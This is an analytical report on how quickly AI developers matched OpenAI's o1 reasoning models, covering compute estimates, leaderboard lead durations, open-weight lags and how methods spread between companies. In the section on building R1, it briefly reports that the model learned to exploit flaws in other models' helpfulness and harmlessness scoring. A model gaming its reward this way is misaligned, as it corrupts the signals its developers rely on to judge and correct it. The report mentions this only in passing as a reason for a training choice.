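Epoch AI estimated o1's compute-equivalent gain at about nine on GPQA Diamond. It also applied the curve-fitting method described earlier to two mathematics benchmarks and to later OpenAI reasoning models, and did a similar analysis of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The results for both companies ranged from about 1 to 100, with a central estimate of around 10. The reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the original model's compute.

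Users can turn Claude 3.7 Sonnet's extended thinking on and off, so Epoch AI could roughly separate the effect of training from the effect of longer answers. The two contributed about equally. If the total gain were tenfold, each would account for a factor of about three, since the factors multiply.

The estimate of 10 is rough. Epoch AI had few models with known compute to fit a curve to, and it had to guess which model each reasoning model started from. For example, OpenAI may have built o3 on GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet may differ from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in more than its reasoning training. The calculation also leaves out the cost of longer answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes 10 to 20 times as much text with extended thinking on, so part of the apparent saving in training becomes a cost to the user. The estimate may also be too low in one respect, because the curve mixes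 models from different years and so includes some gains from better pretraining methods.

The estimate also depends on the choice of benchmarks. The three that Epoch AI used contain mathematics and science questions with clear answers, the kind of task on which this training works best. In a larger set that Epoch AI examined, reasoning brought essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks, and little on creative writing or on guessing where someone took a photograph. DeepSeek's gains were also uneven. Between DeepSeek-V3, its ordinary model, and R1, scores rose from 39.2% to 79.8% on AIME, but only from 42.0% to 49.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs. DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on software tasks because checking each solution takes so long. A factor of 10 is therefore reasonable for mathematics and science in early 2025, but too high for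 language models' work as a whole.

### The followers

Six models from five companies are usually counted as the first responses to o1. The table includes two versions of Google's model, along with OpenAI's releases for comparison. Scores are for single attempts.

| Model | Release | Time after o1-preview | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | – | 44.6% | 73.3% |
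| DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview | 20 November 2024 | 10 weeks | 52.5% | – |
| OpenAI o1 (API version) | 17 December 2024 | 14 weeks | 79.2% | 75.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, first version | 19 December 2024 | 14 weeks | 35.5% | 58.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 19 weeks | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, second version | 21 January 2025 | 19 weeks | 73.3% | 74.2% |
| Kimi k1.5 (Moonshot AI) | January 2025 | 16 to 20 weeks | – | – |
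| Grok 3 (xAI) | 17 February 2025 | 23 weeks | – | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 24 February 2025 | 24 weeks | – | – |

By the formula given earlier, a rival that started level with OpenAI and did not adopt the new method would have needed 6 to 11 months to make up a factor of ten. DeepSeek probably started behind, yet it matched o1-preview on AIME in ten weeks and o1 in just over four months. Ordinary progress is too slow to explain this, so DeepSeek must have been using reasoning training itself.

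Training compute had little effect on which developers could follow with their own reasoning models. Epoch AI estimates that training took 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 3, 3.4 × 10²⁵ for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 4 × 10²⁴ for R1. The largest run used more than a hundred times as much compute as the smallest, yet xAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek released their models within five weeks of one another.

How closely the followers matched OpenAI depends on the test. DeepSeek (2024) advertised R1-Lite-Preview as having "o1-preview-level performance" on two mathematics benchmarks. According to *Reasoning Revealed*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the model beat o1-preview and several other models on three of six reasoning tests. One user in the forum thread *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights* found it level with o1-preview at school competition mathematics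 but noticeably worse than even the original GPT-4 at understanding a short story. This is one person's impression, but it is consistent with a model that had learned to reason on top of a weaker base model.

Google's first attempt scored well below o1-preview on both tests in the table. *Gemini Thinks Faster*, also from DeepLearning.AI, shows that the second attempt, a month later, more than doubled the first one's AIME score. A company with a working version of the method could evidently still have much of the gain left to achieve.

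R1 came closest to o1 overall. DeepSeek's paper includes 11 scores for both models, and o1 was ahead on six of them. Companies choose which results to publish, so outside tests are a useful check. In mathematics tests collected by Epoch AI, o1 scored 73%, the second version of Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking 58% and R1 53%. On the general Epoch Capabilities Index, o1 scored 141, R1 139 and the Gemini model 134. However, OpenAI had announced a better model, o3, a month before DeepSeek released R1.

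### How DeepSeek built R1

R1-Zero could solve hard problems, but it was unpleasant to use. Its reasoning was difficult to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, and it was poor at other work such as writing. To produce R1, DeepSeek went back to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the pretrained model behind R1-Zero, and trained it in four stages:

1. It fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable examples of reasoning.
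2. It ran the reinforcement learning loop, with an additional reward for reasoning in one language.
3. It collected good solutions from the resulting model and fine-tuned the base model again on about 800,000 examples. Roughly 600,000 involved reasoning and the rest covered tasks such as writing.
4. It ran 1,700 more steps of reinforcement learning. In the last 400, other models also scored the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. DeepSeek kept this part short because with longer training the model learned to exploit flaws in the scoring.

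Guo and colleagues tested the model after each stage. For Arena-Hard, in the last column, the model and an older version of GPT-4 answer the same user requests, and the score is how often a judge prefers the model's answer.

| Stage | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 75.8% | 53.6% |
| After stage 1 | 59.0% | 66.1% | 77.0% |
| After stage 2 | 74.0% | 70.7% | 73.2% |
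| After stage 3 | 78.1% | 71.2% | 75.6% |
| R1 | 79.8% | 71.5% | 92.3% |

The four stages made the model much more useful in conversation, but they raised its AIME score by only two points over R1-Zero's, and its science score fell. Most of the reasoning ability came from the basic loop, which is simple enough to describe in a few lines. DeepSeek released R1's weights and used its outputs to train several smaller models.

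The first version of the paper, from January 2025, did not give the cost of the reasoning training, but the *Nature* version, published that September, does. Training R1-Zero took 101,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, which are H100s with slower connections between chips. DeepSeek used 512 of them for a little over eight days. Preparing the examples took another 5,000 chip-hours and training R1 itself took 41,000, for a total of 147,000, or $294,000 at $2 an hour. Pretraining DeepSeek-V3 had taken about 2.7 million chip-hours, so the reasoning training added less than 6%. The total leaves out salaries and experiments, including earlier trials on a model with 30 billion parameters.

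These details make it possible to check Epoch AI's compute estimate. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per active parameter per token, pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI added roughly 6 × 10²³ FLOP for reinforcement learning, assuming that the model wrote 65,536 solutions at each step, but it wrote 512. If the solutions were as long on average as Epoch AI assumed, reinforcement learning took closer to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, about a hundredth of the estimate. The total would then fall from 4 × 10²⁴ to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

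Epoch AI's figure for o1, 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is a guess that assumes OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that the later training added little compute. Epoch AI had inferred GPT-4o's compute, 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, from benchmark scores. The apparent tenfold difference between o1 and R1 therefore comes almost entirely from the difference in pretraining compute between GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. It suggests that DeepSeek was good at training base models with little compute, but it is almost no evidence of whose reasoning training was more efficient.

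### Was it fast copying?

The release dates from these months fit the common account that OpenAI made a breakthrough and its rivals copied it within weeks, but they also fit accounts in which the rivals had a head start.

DeepSeek had published much of what it needed before OpenAI announced o1. Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO in *DeepSeekMath*, published in February 2024, seven months before o1. They used it to raise a 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%, a useful gain but much smaller than o1's. By September 2024 DeepSeek had an algorithm and people who had used it, but no published evidence that reinforcement learning could produce improvements as large as o1's. The announcement of o1 supplied that evidence, which may have been the most important thing DeepSeek learned from OpenAI.

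Other rivals may have been doing similar work already. When Google released the second version of its reasoning model, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wrote in a post quoted by VentureBeat that Google had been pioneering planning systems of this type for more than a decade, starting with programs like AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go. Google had an obvious reason to say this after a competitor released a reasoning model first, but it does have a long record in reinforcement learning. Moonshot published its paper on Kimi k1.5 in the same month as DeepSeek's on R1, too soon for either company to have worked from the other's paper. Both may have been responding to o1 or following the same earlier research.

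The training times don't show whether DeepSeek began serious work before or after seeing o1. Its final runs for R1-Zero and R1 took less than 12 days in all, so it could have begun after seeing o1 and still released R1-Lite-Preview in November, but it could equally have begun months earlier. Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are weaker evidence of how much companies learned from o1, because both came out after DeepSeek had published its training method.

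DeepSeek's true lag was probably longer than the ten weeks between the two releases, but nobody outside OpenAI knows by how much. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had reportedly been working on reasoning models since 2023, and it had scores for the full o1 three months before it released that model.

It also helped the followers that OpenAI had not yet put much compute into the method. Amodei wrote in January 2025 that every company was still spending little on this kind of reinforcement learning, and that moving from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for very large gains. A rival with a good base model could therefore match o1's reasoning training for a modest sum. OpenAI used about ten times as much compute to train reasoning in o3 as in o1, so matching o3 took knowledge and more money.

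Results also varied among developers who adopted the loop. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 hours of chip time to compare recipes and estimate the accuracy at which each would stop improving, however much compute a developer added. DeepSeek's published version of GRPO levelled off at a lower accuracy than the best recipe they found. Doing the arithmetic in the model's last layer with greater precision, a seemingly minor change, raised the ceiling on their mathematics problems from 52% to 61%. Developers could learn the general idea from o1's announcement, but they had to find details like this through their own experiments or wait for someone to publish them.

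Anthropic may have reimplemented reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement, but the evidence is hearsay. In a footnote to Epoch AI's April 2026 essay on whether developers with less compute can keep up, the writer reports hearing this "through word of mouth". The writer found it believable but offered no document or named witness. "Reimplemented" could mean anything from a small experiment that showed the same effect to a model as good as o1. Anthropic did not release a reasoning model until 24 February 2025, more than five months after o1-preview. If the story is true, Anthropic spent most of that time on work other than discovering the method, such as improving the model, testing it and deciding how to sell it.

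## How long leads have lasted since 2023

In July 2026, Epoch AI compared how long leads had lasted by counting the days each model held the highest score on the ECI. GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus passed it. The next longest leads were 98 days for o1 and 96 days for o1-mini, a smaller reasoning model that OpenAI released on the same day as o1-preview. Seventeen models had led since GPT-4, with a median lead of about seven weeks.

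### Leads by model and by company

These figures exaggerate how much leads have shortened, because a company can replace its own model at the top. OpenAI ended o1-mini's time in first place with o1, and GPT-5's with GPT-5 Pro. In about half of all cases, the new leader came from the same company as the old one. Joining up each company's successive leaders, using Epoch AI's scores and dates, gives a different picture:

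| Company in the lead | Its leading models | Start | Days | Overtaken by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | March 2023 | 352 | Claude 3 Opus |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 40 | GPT-4 Turbo |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o | April 2024 | 72 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 84 | o1-mini |
| OpenAI | o1-mini, o1 | September 2024 | 194 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
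| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 22 | o3 |
| OpenAI | o3, o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro | April 2025 | 216 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 23 | GPT-5.2 Pro |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro to GPT-5.5 Pro | December 2025 | at least 187 | still ahead in mid-June 2026 |

The median leading model since GPT-4 has held the lead for about a seventh as long as GPT-4 did. But OpenAI as a company has had three later leads that each lasted more than half as long as GPT-4's.

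It is uncertain how long GPT-4's lead lasted because Epoch AI has no score for the first version of GPT-4 Turbo, from November 2023. If that version was as good as the April 2024 version, Claude 3 Opus never took first place, and OpenAI's first lead lasted 464 days.

Many later changes at the top are too small to mean much. Epoch AI counts any higher score as a new leader, even when the difference is smaller than the uncertainty in the scores, and refitting the index can change the order. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro led for two weeks in February and March 2026 in the scores Epoch AI published that May, but it never led in the later set. In June 2026 Epoch AI listed Claude Fable 5 one point above GPT-5.5 Pro, according to the news site ProPakistani, but the later scores put GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 0.3 points. Globaia, which uses Epoch AI's data, counts 12 changes of leading company between GPT-4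 and the record score of 174 in late 2026, while the table shows eight up to June.

### How long rivals took to reach each level

Time at the top is also different from a capability lead, which depends only on when a rival reaches the old level. For OpenAI's main models, the same scores give these catch-up lags:

| Model | ECI | First rival to score as high | Lag in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 125.8 | Claude 3 Opus | 352 |
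| o1-mini | 136.6 | DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| o1 | 142.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98 |
| o3 | 147.1 | Grok 4 | 84 |
| o3-pro | 148.0 | Gemini 3 Pro | 161 |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | Gemini 3 Pro | 103 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 157.9 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 84 |

After GPT-4, most of the lags are between three and four months, with no clear trend. The exception is o3-pro, whose lag depends on how strictly one defines a match. Grok 4 came within a point of o3-pro's score after 29 days.

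### GPT-4 and o1 compared

By the formula given earlier, a tenfold advantage that nobody copied would last 5 to 12 months. Rivals needed only 130 days to reach o1-mini's level and 98 to reach o1's. To close a tenfold gap in 130 days through ordinary progress, a rival would have to increase its effective compute about 640-fold a year. This again suggests that the rivals adopted reasoning training themselves.

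The calculation assumes that the method was equivalent to a tenfold increase in effective compute, an estimate from mathematics and science tests. If the gain across all subjects was only fourfold and rivals' effective compute grew 50-fold a year, ordinary progress would have closed the gap in 129 days. However, the index suggests that the gain was more than fourfold. On its release, o1-mini scored 6.6 points more than the best rival model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year, so the gap was equal to about 13 months of their progress.

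DeepSeek's scores are better evidence than the lags. DeepSeek-V3, released on 26 December 2024, scores 133.0, and R1, released 25 days later, scores 139.7. DeepSeek built both on the same pretrained model, so most of the 6.7-point difference must come from the later training rather than from ordinary progress.

OpenAI's o1 had a shorter lead than GPT-4, but it is hard to tell whether this was because its lead came from a new method rather than from scale, since several other things also changed between 2023 and 2025.

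OpenAI's rivals were in a stronger position when it released o1-mini than when it released GPT-4. Anthropic had the top model on the index until the day o1-mini came out. When GPT-4 came out, rivals were already well behind, and Claude 2, which Anthropic released four months later, scored 119.4, still more than six points below GPT-4. Part of GPT-4's year at the top therefore came from progress OpenAI had made earlier.

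There were also more competitors. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* suggests two readings of Epoch AI's chart, either that GPT-4 was an outlier or that competition has since become much fiercer, with faster but smaller jumps. More competitors shorten leads even if none works faster. If every rival has the same independent chance of catching up in a given month, doubling the number of rivals halves the expected wait for the first. On that assumption, the number of serious rivals would have had to grow 3.6-fold to cut 352 days to 98. New entrants can't be the whole explanation, though. Google and Anthropic were the first to match GPT-4, and Google was also the first to pass o1, while Anthropic came within a point of it after 69 days with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

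Google and Anthropic had far more chips by then, and Anthropic had far more money. This may have helped them build the strong base models required for reasoning training. But DeepSeek reached o1-mini's level with much less compute than either.

More frequent releases shorten measured lags too, since a rival's progress becomes visible only when it releases something. This affects the lags measured in 2026, when Anthropic released four flagship models in the 18 weeks from early February. Release frequency explains little of the difference in lag between GPT-4 and o1, because Anthropic released a new leading model every 14 to 19 weeks from July 2023 to February 2025.

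Faster progress across the whole field is harder to rule out as an explanation. By Epoch AI's measure, the field has advanced 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, a 6.6-point lead would last less than six months, compared with 13 months at the old pace. But reasoning training caused much of the acceleration, so correcting for the faster pace also removes part of the effect the comparison is meant to measure.

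The median lead has lasted seven weeks, mainly because the typical new leader has beaten the previous one by only about 1.6 points. The top score rises 14 points a year, so it gains 1.6 points in about six weeks. Ordinary progress is enough to explain such short leads, without any copying.

Even with a perfect correction for all these changes, we could compare only one clear scaling lead with one clear method lead. The dates are consistent with rivals matching methods sooner than scale, but two cases are too few to establish a general rule.

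### Chinese and open-weight followers

The first rival to catch up may be unusually good, so tracking a whole group of developers is also useful. For each day since 2023, Epoch AI has taken the best Chinese model and measured how long ago the best American model was last at or below its level, treating scores within one point as equal. Through the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of 7 months. The gap ranged from 4 months to 14, and the longest was the time a Chinese model took to surpass GPT-4.

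DeepSeek responded to the first reasoning models faster than Chinese developers caught up with later models. R1 passed o1-mini after about four months, but Epoch AI's later scores imply that Chinese developers needed seven months to match the full o1, nine to match o3 and eight to match GPT-5.

The gap for open-weight models is usually smaller. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) estimate that it has averaged four months, or 8 ECI points, since January 2026. Epoch AI's previous estimate, from October 2025, was three months. The top score was rising faster than usual, by almost 11 points between early October 2025 and late April 2026. At the usual 14 points a year, a gain of 8 points would take seven months.

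Open-weight models are further behind closed models on tests whose questions are not public. The lag can be measured as the number of months between a closed model first passing a score threshold on a benchmark and an open-weight model doing the same, with thresholds usually set every five percentage points. Across 17 benchmarks, this lag was 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 months on public ones in the first half of 2026. On both kinds of test, it was shortest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since.

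The likely reasons are tuning to well-known benchmarks, mentioned earlier, and deliberate or accidental training on the public questions. The private tests also have flaws. Testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and a faulty setup there can lower the scores. Some tests are also only partly private. OpenAI had access to material from FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and such access could make closed models look further ahead than they are.

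The most recent figures come from Sebastian Raschka, a machine learning researcher and author. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Raschka used the Progress Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, he measured the time from the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as high to the day the open-weight model's weights became public.

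| Open-weight model | Lag when the weights came out |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, July 2024) | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI, November 2026) | 64 days |
| Ergo (Amazon, December 2026) | 175 days |

The best Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched Claude Fable 5.1, while the best American one, Ergo, matched the older Claude Fable 5. This put the Chinese model about three months ahead. These figures do not support the finding that the gap was smallest in January 2025, because R1's lag was longer than that of three other models.

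### Why the measures disagree

The estimates range from two months to ten, partly because they measure different things. Raschka measures the lag on the day of release, when it is shortest. A follower's lag grows by a day every day until it releases something better. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag had reached 93 days by 3 December. If Moonshot waits six months before its next release, its average lag over that time will be about five months. Epoch AI's daily comparison of Chinese and American models includes the time between releases.

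The length of the gap also depends on the index. On the Progress Index, R1 matched the level OpenAI had reached in September 2024, which gives the 130-day gap. On the ECI, R1 scores higher than both of OpenAI's September models, so the first closed model at its level was o1, released 34 days before R1.

The measured length of a lead also depends on whether analysts start from the leader or the follower. They can measure how long others took to match the leader's level, but not yet for the newest models, because nobody has caught up with them. Analysts who start from the follower can always find a past date when a leader reached the level it has matched, but this measures the age of that level. The two results differ whenever a follower skips past one level and lands just below the next, as R1 did on the ECI.

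The estimates also cover different groups and periods. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, yet their average lag is longer than that of open-weight models as a whole. The Chinese average includes the 14 months Chinese models took to pass GPT-4, while the open-weight estimates of three and four months are more recent. Until mid-2024, Meta's Llama models also kept the open-weight gap smaller than the Chinese gap.

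### Catching up without copying

These lags don't show how the followers caught up. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, show that under certain conditions followers can close a gap without learning anything from the leader. In their model, each developer spends money on raising its capabilities to beat its rivals in direct comparisons. The capability each developer gets from a given amount of spending is fixed, and no knowledge passes between developers.

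Leads shrink because investment has diminishing returns. If capability equals the natural logarithm of all the money a developer has invested, a leader that has invested 100 units is ahead of a follower that has invested 10 by ln(100 / 10) = 2.30. If each invests 10 more, the gap shrinks to ln(110 / 20) = 1.70, because the same sum helps the follower more, and competition gives the follower a reason to spend it.

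Raman and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, a follower's improvement in each period is at least

β × (its gap to the leader), where β = *pμ* / (*M* + *pμ*)

Here *p* is the minimum competitive value of a small improvement, *μ* measures how much a trailing developer can still gain from extra investment relative to how far behind it is, and *M* is the upper limit on how steeply the cost of investing rises. If *pμ* equals *M*, β is one half, so the trailing developer closes at least half the gap to the leader's present level in each period.

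These conditions are hard to meet. In the example above, if the leader invested 100 more units and the follower 10 more, both totals would double and the gap would stay at 2.30. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that gaps between developers may persist if their investments diverge. Most companies competing with OpenAI or Anthropic are in this situation.

They also looked for catch-up in data from LM Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. The data cover 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026. When a developer was 10 rating points further behind the best rival in a category, such as coding or creative writing, its next release improved by an extra 4.8 points. The relationship was positive for 10 of the 12 developers with enough releases to test. From July 2024 to September 2026, the leader's advantage over the tenth-ranked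 model fell by 53%, and its advantage over the fiftieth fell by 66%. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader grew by a factor of 2.4.

As in the model of Fogelson and colleagues, such convergence can occur while the lag in months stays constant or grows. The tenth-ranked model also gets closer to the first simply because companies release more models. The ratings can't show whether a developer improved through its own investment or by borrowing from the leader. The proof establishes that developers can catch up without copying, but not how common copying is.

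Diminishing returns could explain part of R1's rapid progress, because companies had spent so little on reasoning training by then that a small investment still brought a large gain.

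## How knowledge of a method reaches rivals

DeepSeek, Google and Anthropic all released reasoning models within six months of o1, too soon for ordinary progress to explain. They had already done some of the research, but they could also learn from OpenAI. Knowledge of a method can reach rivals through published papers, employees who change jobs or talk to friends, the behaviour of a product, and theft. Rivals also learn something from seeing that a method works, even if they don't know how it works.

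### Why methods are hard to contain

Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, studied how AI companies could protect their methods, with help from 20 specialists in AI and security. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) defines an "algorithmic insight" as a technique or piece of design know-how that materially improves an AI system.

Many insights can be stated briefly. The rule DeepSeek used to score solutions when it trained R1 fits on one line, and an engineer could explain it in a minute. The finished model takes up 671 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. A company can keep a file that large on a few servers and watch for anyone copying it. It can't guard an idea this way, because the idea is also in code on laptops, design documents, chat messages and the memory of everyone who worked on it.

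An insight can also be much easier to pass on than to find. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 hours of chip time in a study that showed the value of more precise arithmetic in a model's last layer, a finding that anyone can now state in a sentence.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list four properties that affect how hard an insight is to protect: its size, the number of employees who need it for their work, the places where it exists, and whether outsiders can detect it from the product. They see no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to protect. The transformer, the design behind most large language models, was a major advance, but its central idea is compact. Participants in their workshop thought such an idea could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

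Some methods are harder to pass on because nobody could memorise them. A custom training pipeline, for example, can run to tens of thousands of lines of code. A rival also needs enough chips, data and skilled engineers to use what it learns. But a good method stays useful for longer than a stolen model, because the rival can apply it to every model it trains afterwards.

### Papers and open-weight models

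Publication spreads a method to the most people. DeepSeek's paper on R1 described the training loop and the four stages that followed, so any developer with a good base model could try them. Rivals learned more from the released weights, because they could examine the architecture and test the model as much as they liked. Developers of open-weight models still withhold some details, including the mix of data they train on.

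A paper can matter even if the other leading companies already know its contents. DeepMind's 2022 paper on training smaller models on more text, for example, presented what researchers call the Chinchilla scaling laws. Buck, an AI safety researcher who works outside the leading companies, writes in the 2026 post *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* that people at OpenAI and Anthropic already knew these results. The paper therefore mainly helped everyone else, including developers still trying to match GPT-3.

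A method known to several companies stays secret only until one of them publishes it. If each company that knows a method has a 10% chance of publishing it in any quarter, the method has a 66% chance of staying secret for a year when one company knows it (0.9⁴) and a 12% chance when five do (0.9²⁰). Real decisions to publish aren't independent, but the example shows why one company's silence can do little to keep a method secret. OpenAI announced o1 without publishing how it trained the model, and four months later DeepSeek published a method that achieved similar results.

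### Job moves and informal talk

Employees take knowledge with them when they leave. In *What It Takes to Compete in AI with the Latent Space Podcast* (Schneider and Hauser, 2024), Shawn Wang, who co-hosts a podcast for AI engineers, said that people leave the large AI companies all the time and then talk. Courts in California, where many of these companies are based, generally won't enforce non-compete agreements, which bar employees from joining a competitor. A researcher who moves from OpenAI to Anthropic isn't allowed to take files or disclose trade secrets, but can use general skills and experience. The line between trade secrets and general experience is hard to draw, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that former employees may not realise that something they know is proprietary.

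Wang and Fanelli discussed two companies whose founders had worked at rivals. Some founders of the French company Mistral had co-written Meta's paper on its Llama models, and Mistral's early models were better than Llama for their size. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, but Fanelli noted that Anthropic's models had reached only the level of GPT-3.5, the model before GPT-4. The founders had left before OpenAI trained GPT-4, so they could take only what OpenAI knew at the time. Anthropic also had far less money and fewer chips than OpenAI, so its slower progress doesn't show how much the founders' knowledge helped.

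People also share information without changing jobs. Asked how unpublished work gets out, Wang answered, "honestly, just San Francisco parties." Many researchers at competing companies have studied or worked together. In *The Sources of Innovation*, the economist von Hippel (1988) explained why engineers in older industries also shared information with competitors. Much of the know-how they needed was too specialised to appear in print, and working it out themselves could be slow and expensive. The people most likely to have it were engineers at competing firms.

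Buck reports from first-hand experience that AI researchers occasionally volunteer what seem to be important company secrets, and that friends at one company are a good source of gossip about another. Leaks can also be public. The programmer George Hotz described GPT-4 on Wang and Fanelli's podcast as a mixture of experts, which OpenAI had not disclosed. In this design, only part of the network works on each piece of text.

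Engineers can learn what to try from a leak like that, but they still have to do most of the work. Fanelli calculated that a model of the size Hotz described would need about 3.5 terabytes of memory, or 43 H100 chips, just to run. A company would need specialists in algorithms, large computer systems and hardware to train one. Fanelli added that some OpenAI employees might have unique ideas but be unable to use them elsewhere without such a team.

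### What a product reveals

Customers can sometimes notice a method by using the product. Users of o1 could see that it took time to think before answering, and ARC Prize measured how long it took per puzzle. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the concept of reasoning models as an insight that outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer. Speed also gives clues about a model's size, because smaller models usually produce text faster. Epoch AI judged from the speed of OpenAI's "mini" models that they plausibly had several times fewer parameters than the full versions.

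Other methods leave no visible trace. A better way of filtering training data may make a model more accurate, but so would more compute or a different architecture, and a user can't tell which of these the developer changed. Leads from such methods may last longer than the lead from reasoning models did. This is hard to check, because outsiders can only study the methods that have become public.

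### Theft

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways to steal a method, from bribing an employee to intercepting the signals that electronic equipment gives off. The specialists they consulted were most worried about attacks that exploit people. They thought even an amateur with a budget of $1,000 could take advantage of exposed passwords, badly configured systems or a talkative former employee. In a 2016 experiment at 46 companies in eight countries, hired testers obtained sensitive information by looking at screens in 91% of attempts, and in about half of all attempts they needed less than 15 minutes.

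The best-known case in AI involves a former Google employee, a Chinese national. In February 2025 American prosecutors published an expanded indictment accusing him of uploading confidential technical information and leaving to start a technology company. The case shows that an insider can take such material out of a company, but not that a rival used it to train a better model.

Schneider asked his guests how much a government would gain by stealing GPT-4's weights and reading OpenAI's emails for several months. Wang replied that the government would still lack much of what OpenAI knew about training very large models, because that knowledge came from experience with a particular data centre. Fanelli said a thief would already be two years behind by the time it had the model running. A one-off theft provides only what the company knew at the time, so a thief that can't do its own research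 soon falls behind again.

### Learning that something is possible

Researchers usually have more ideas than they can test. Suppose a company has ten ideas that look equally promising, but only one works, and each takes two months to test. If it tests them one at a time in random order, it will need 5.5 attempts on average, or 11 months, to find the one that works. If a rival's product reveals which one works, the company needs only two months. It can also justify putting many more people and chips on the problem, because it no longer risks finding nothing. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect, after the running barrier that others broke soon after the first athlete did.

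An example from biology shows how much a team can achieve with this knowledge and a short description. In late 2020 DeepMind entered the CASP14 contest with AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. The organisers score each team by comparing its results with the average and adding up the differences. AlphaFold 2 scored 244.0 and the runner-up 92.1, according to *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough*. DeepMind described the system in a 30-minute talk but did not say when it would publish the details.

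A group led by David Baker at the University of Washington set out to build something similar, which they called RoseTTAFold. Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021), in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*, list five ideas they knew from DeepMind's presentation:

1. AlphaFold 2 started from the aligned sequences of related proteins instead of statistics calculated from them.
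2. It used attention, a technique that lets a network relate distant parts of a sequence.
3. It passed information back and forth between two tracks, one for the sequence and one for the distances between its parts.
4. It adjusted the three-dimensional coordinates directly, using a type of network suited to objects that can rotate.
5. DeepMind trained the whole system together, using errors in the final shape to correct every part.

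They did not know the exact architecture, the formulas DeepMind used to measure errors in training, or its other training techniques. To fill the gaps, they tried many ways of connecting the parts. They first built a two-track network, then improved it with an idea of their own, a third track for three-dimensional coordinates. The group released RoseTTAFold in June 2021 and published its paper on 15 July, the same day DeepMind published *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*.

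RoseTTAFold outperformed every other system from the contest except AlphaFold 2. Its average TM-score, which measures how closely a predicted shape matches the real one, was 80.3%, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI read both figures off a graph, so they are approximate. It also estimated that RoseTTAFold took about half as much compute to train as AlphaFold 2. Baek and colleagues suggested that limited hardware might explain part of the gap in accuracy. DeepMind reported using several chips for days on a single prediction, while RoseTTAFold needed about ten minutes on one chip after an initial database search.

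Baker's group had learned five specific ideas as well as the fact that the result was possible, so the example doesn't isolate the effect of knowing that fact. Baker told *Science*, in a remark quoted by GeekWire, "Our work is really based on their advances." The group was also unusually well prepared, having finished second in the contest. The case shows that experts can come close to matching a rival's result without a paper or code, but a less experienced team might have learned much less from the same talk.

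OpenAI revealed even less about o1. Buck traces its method to the Q* project, which existed by November 2023, and says OpenAI kept the model secret for the ten months before release. He has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed its competitors already knew about the method. If so, competitors had learned less from ten months of gossip than OpenAI feared, yet DeepSeek had a competing product ten weeks after the launch. This would suggest that competitors find a working model much more persuasive than a rumour. But the account is second-hand, and DeepSeek may have started work before the launch.

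### How quickly secrets leak in other industries

In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield published a survey of 100 American firms on how quickly industrial secrets reach rivals. On average, rivals learned of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months. They generally learned in detail how it worked within about a year.

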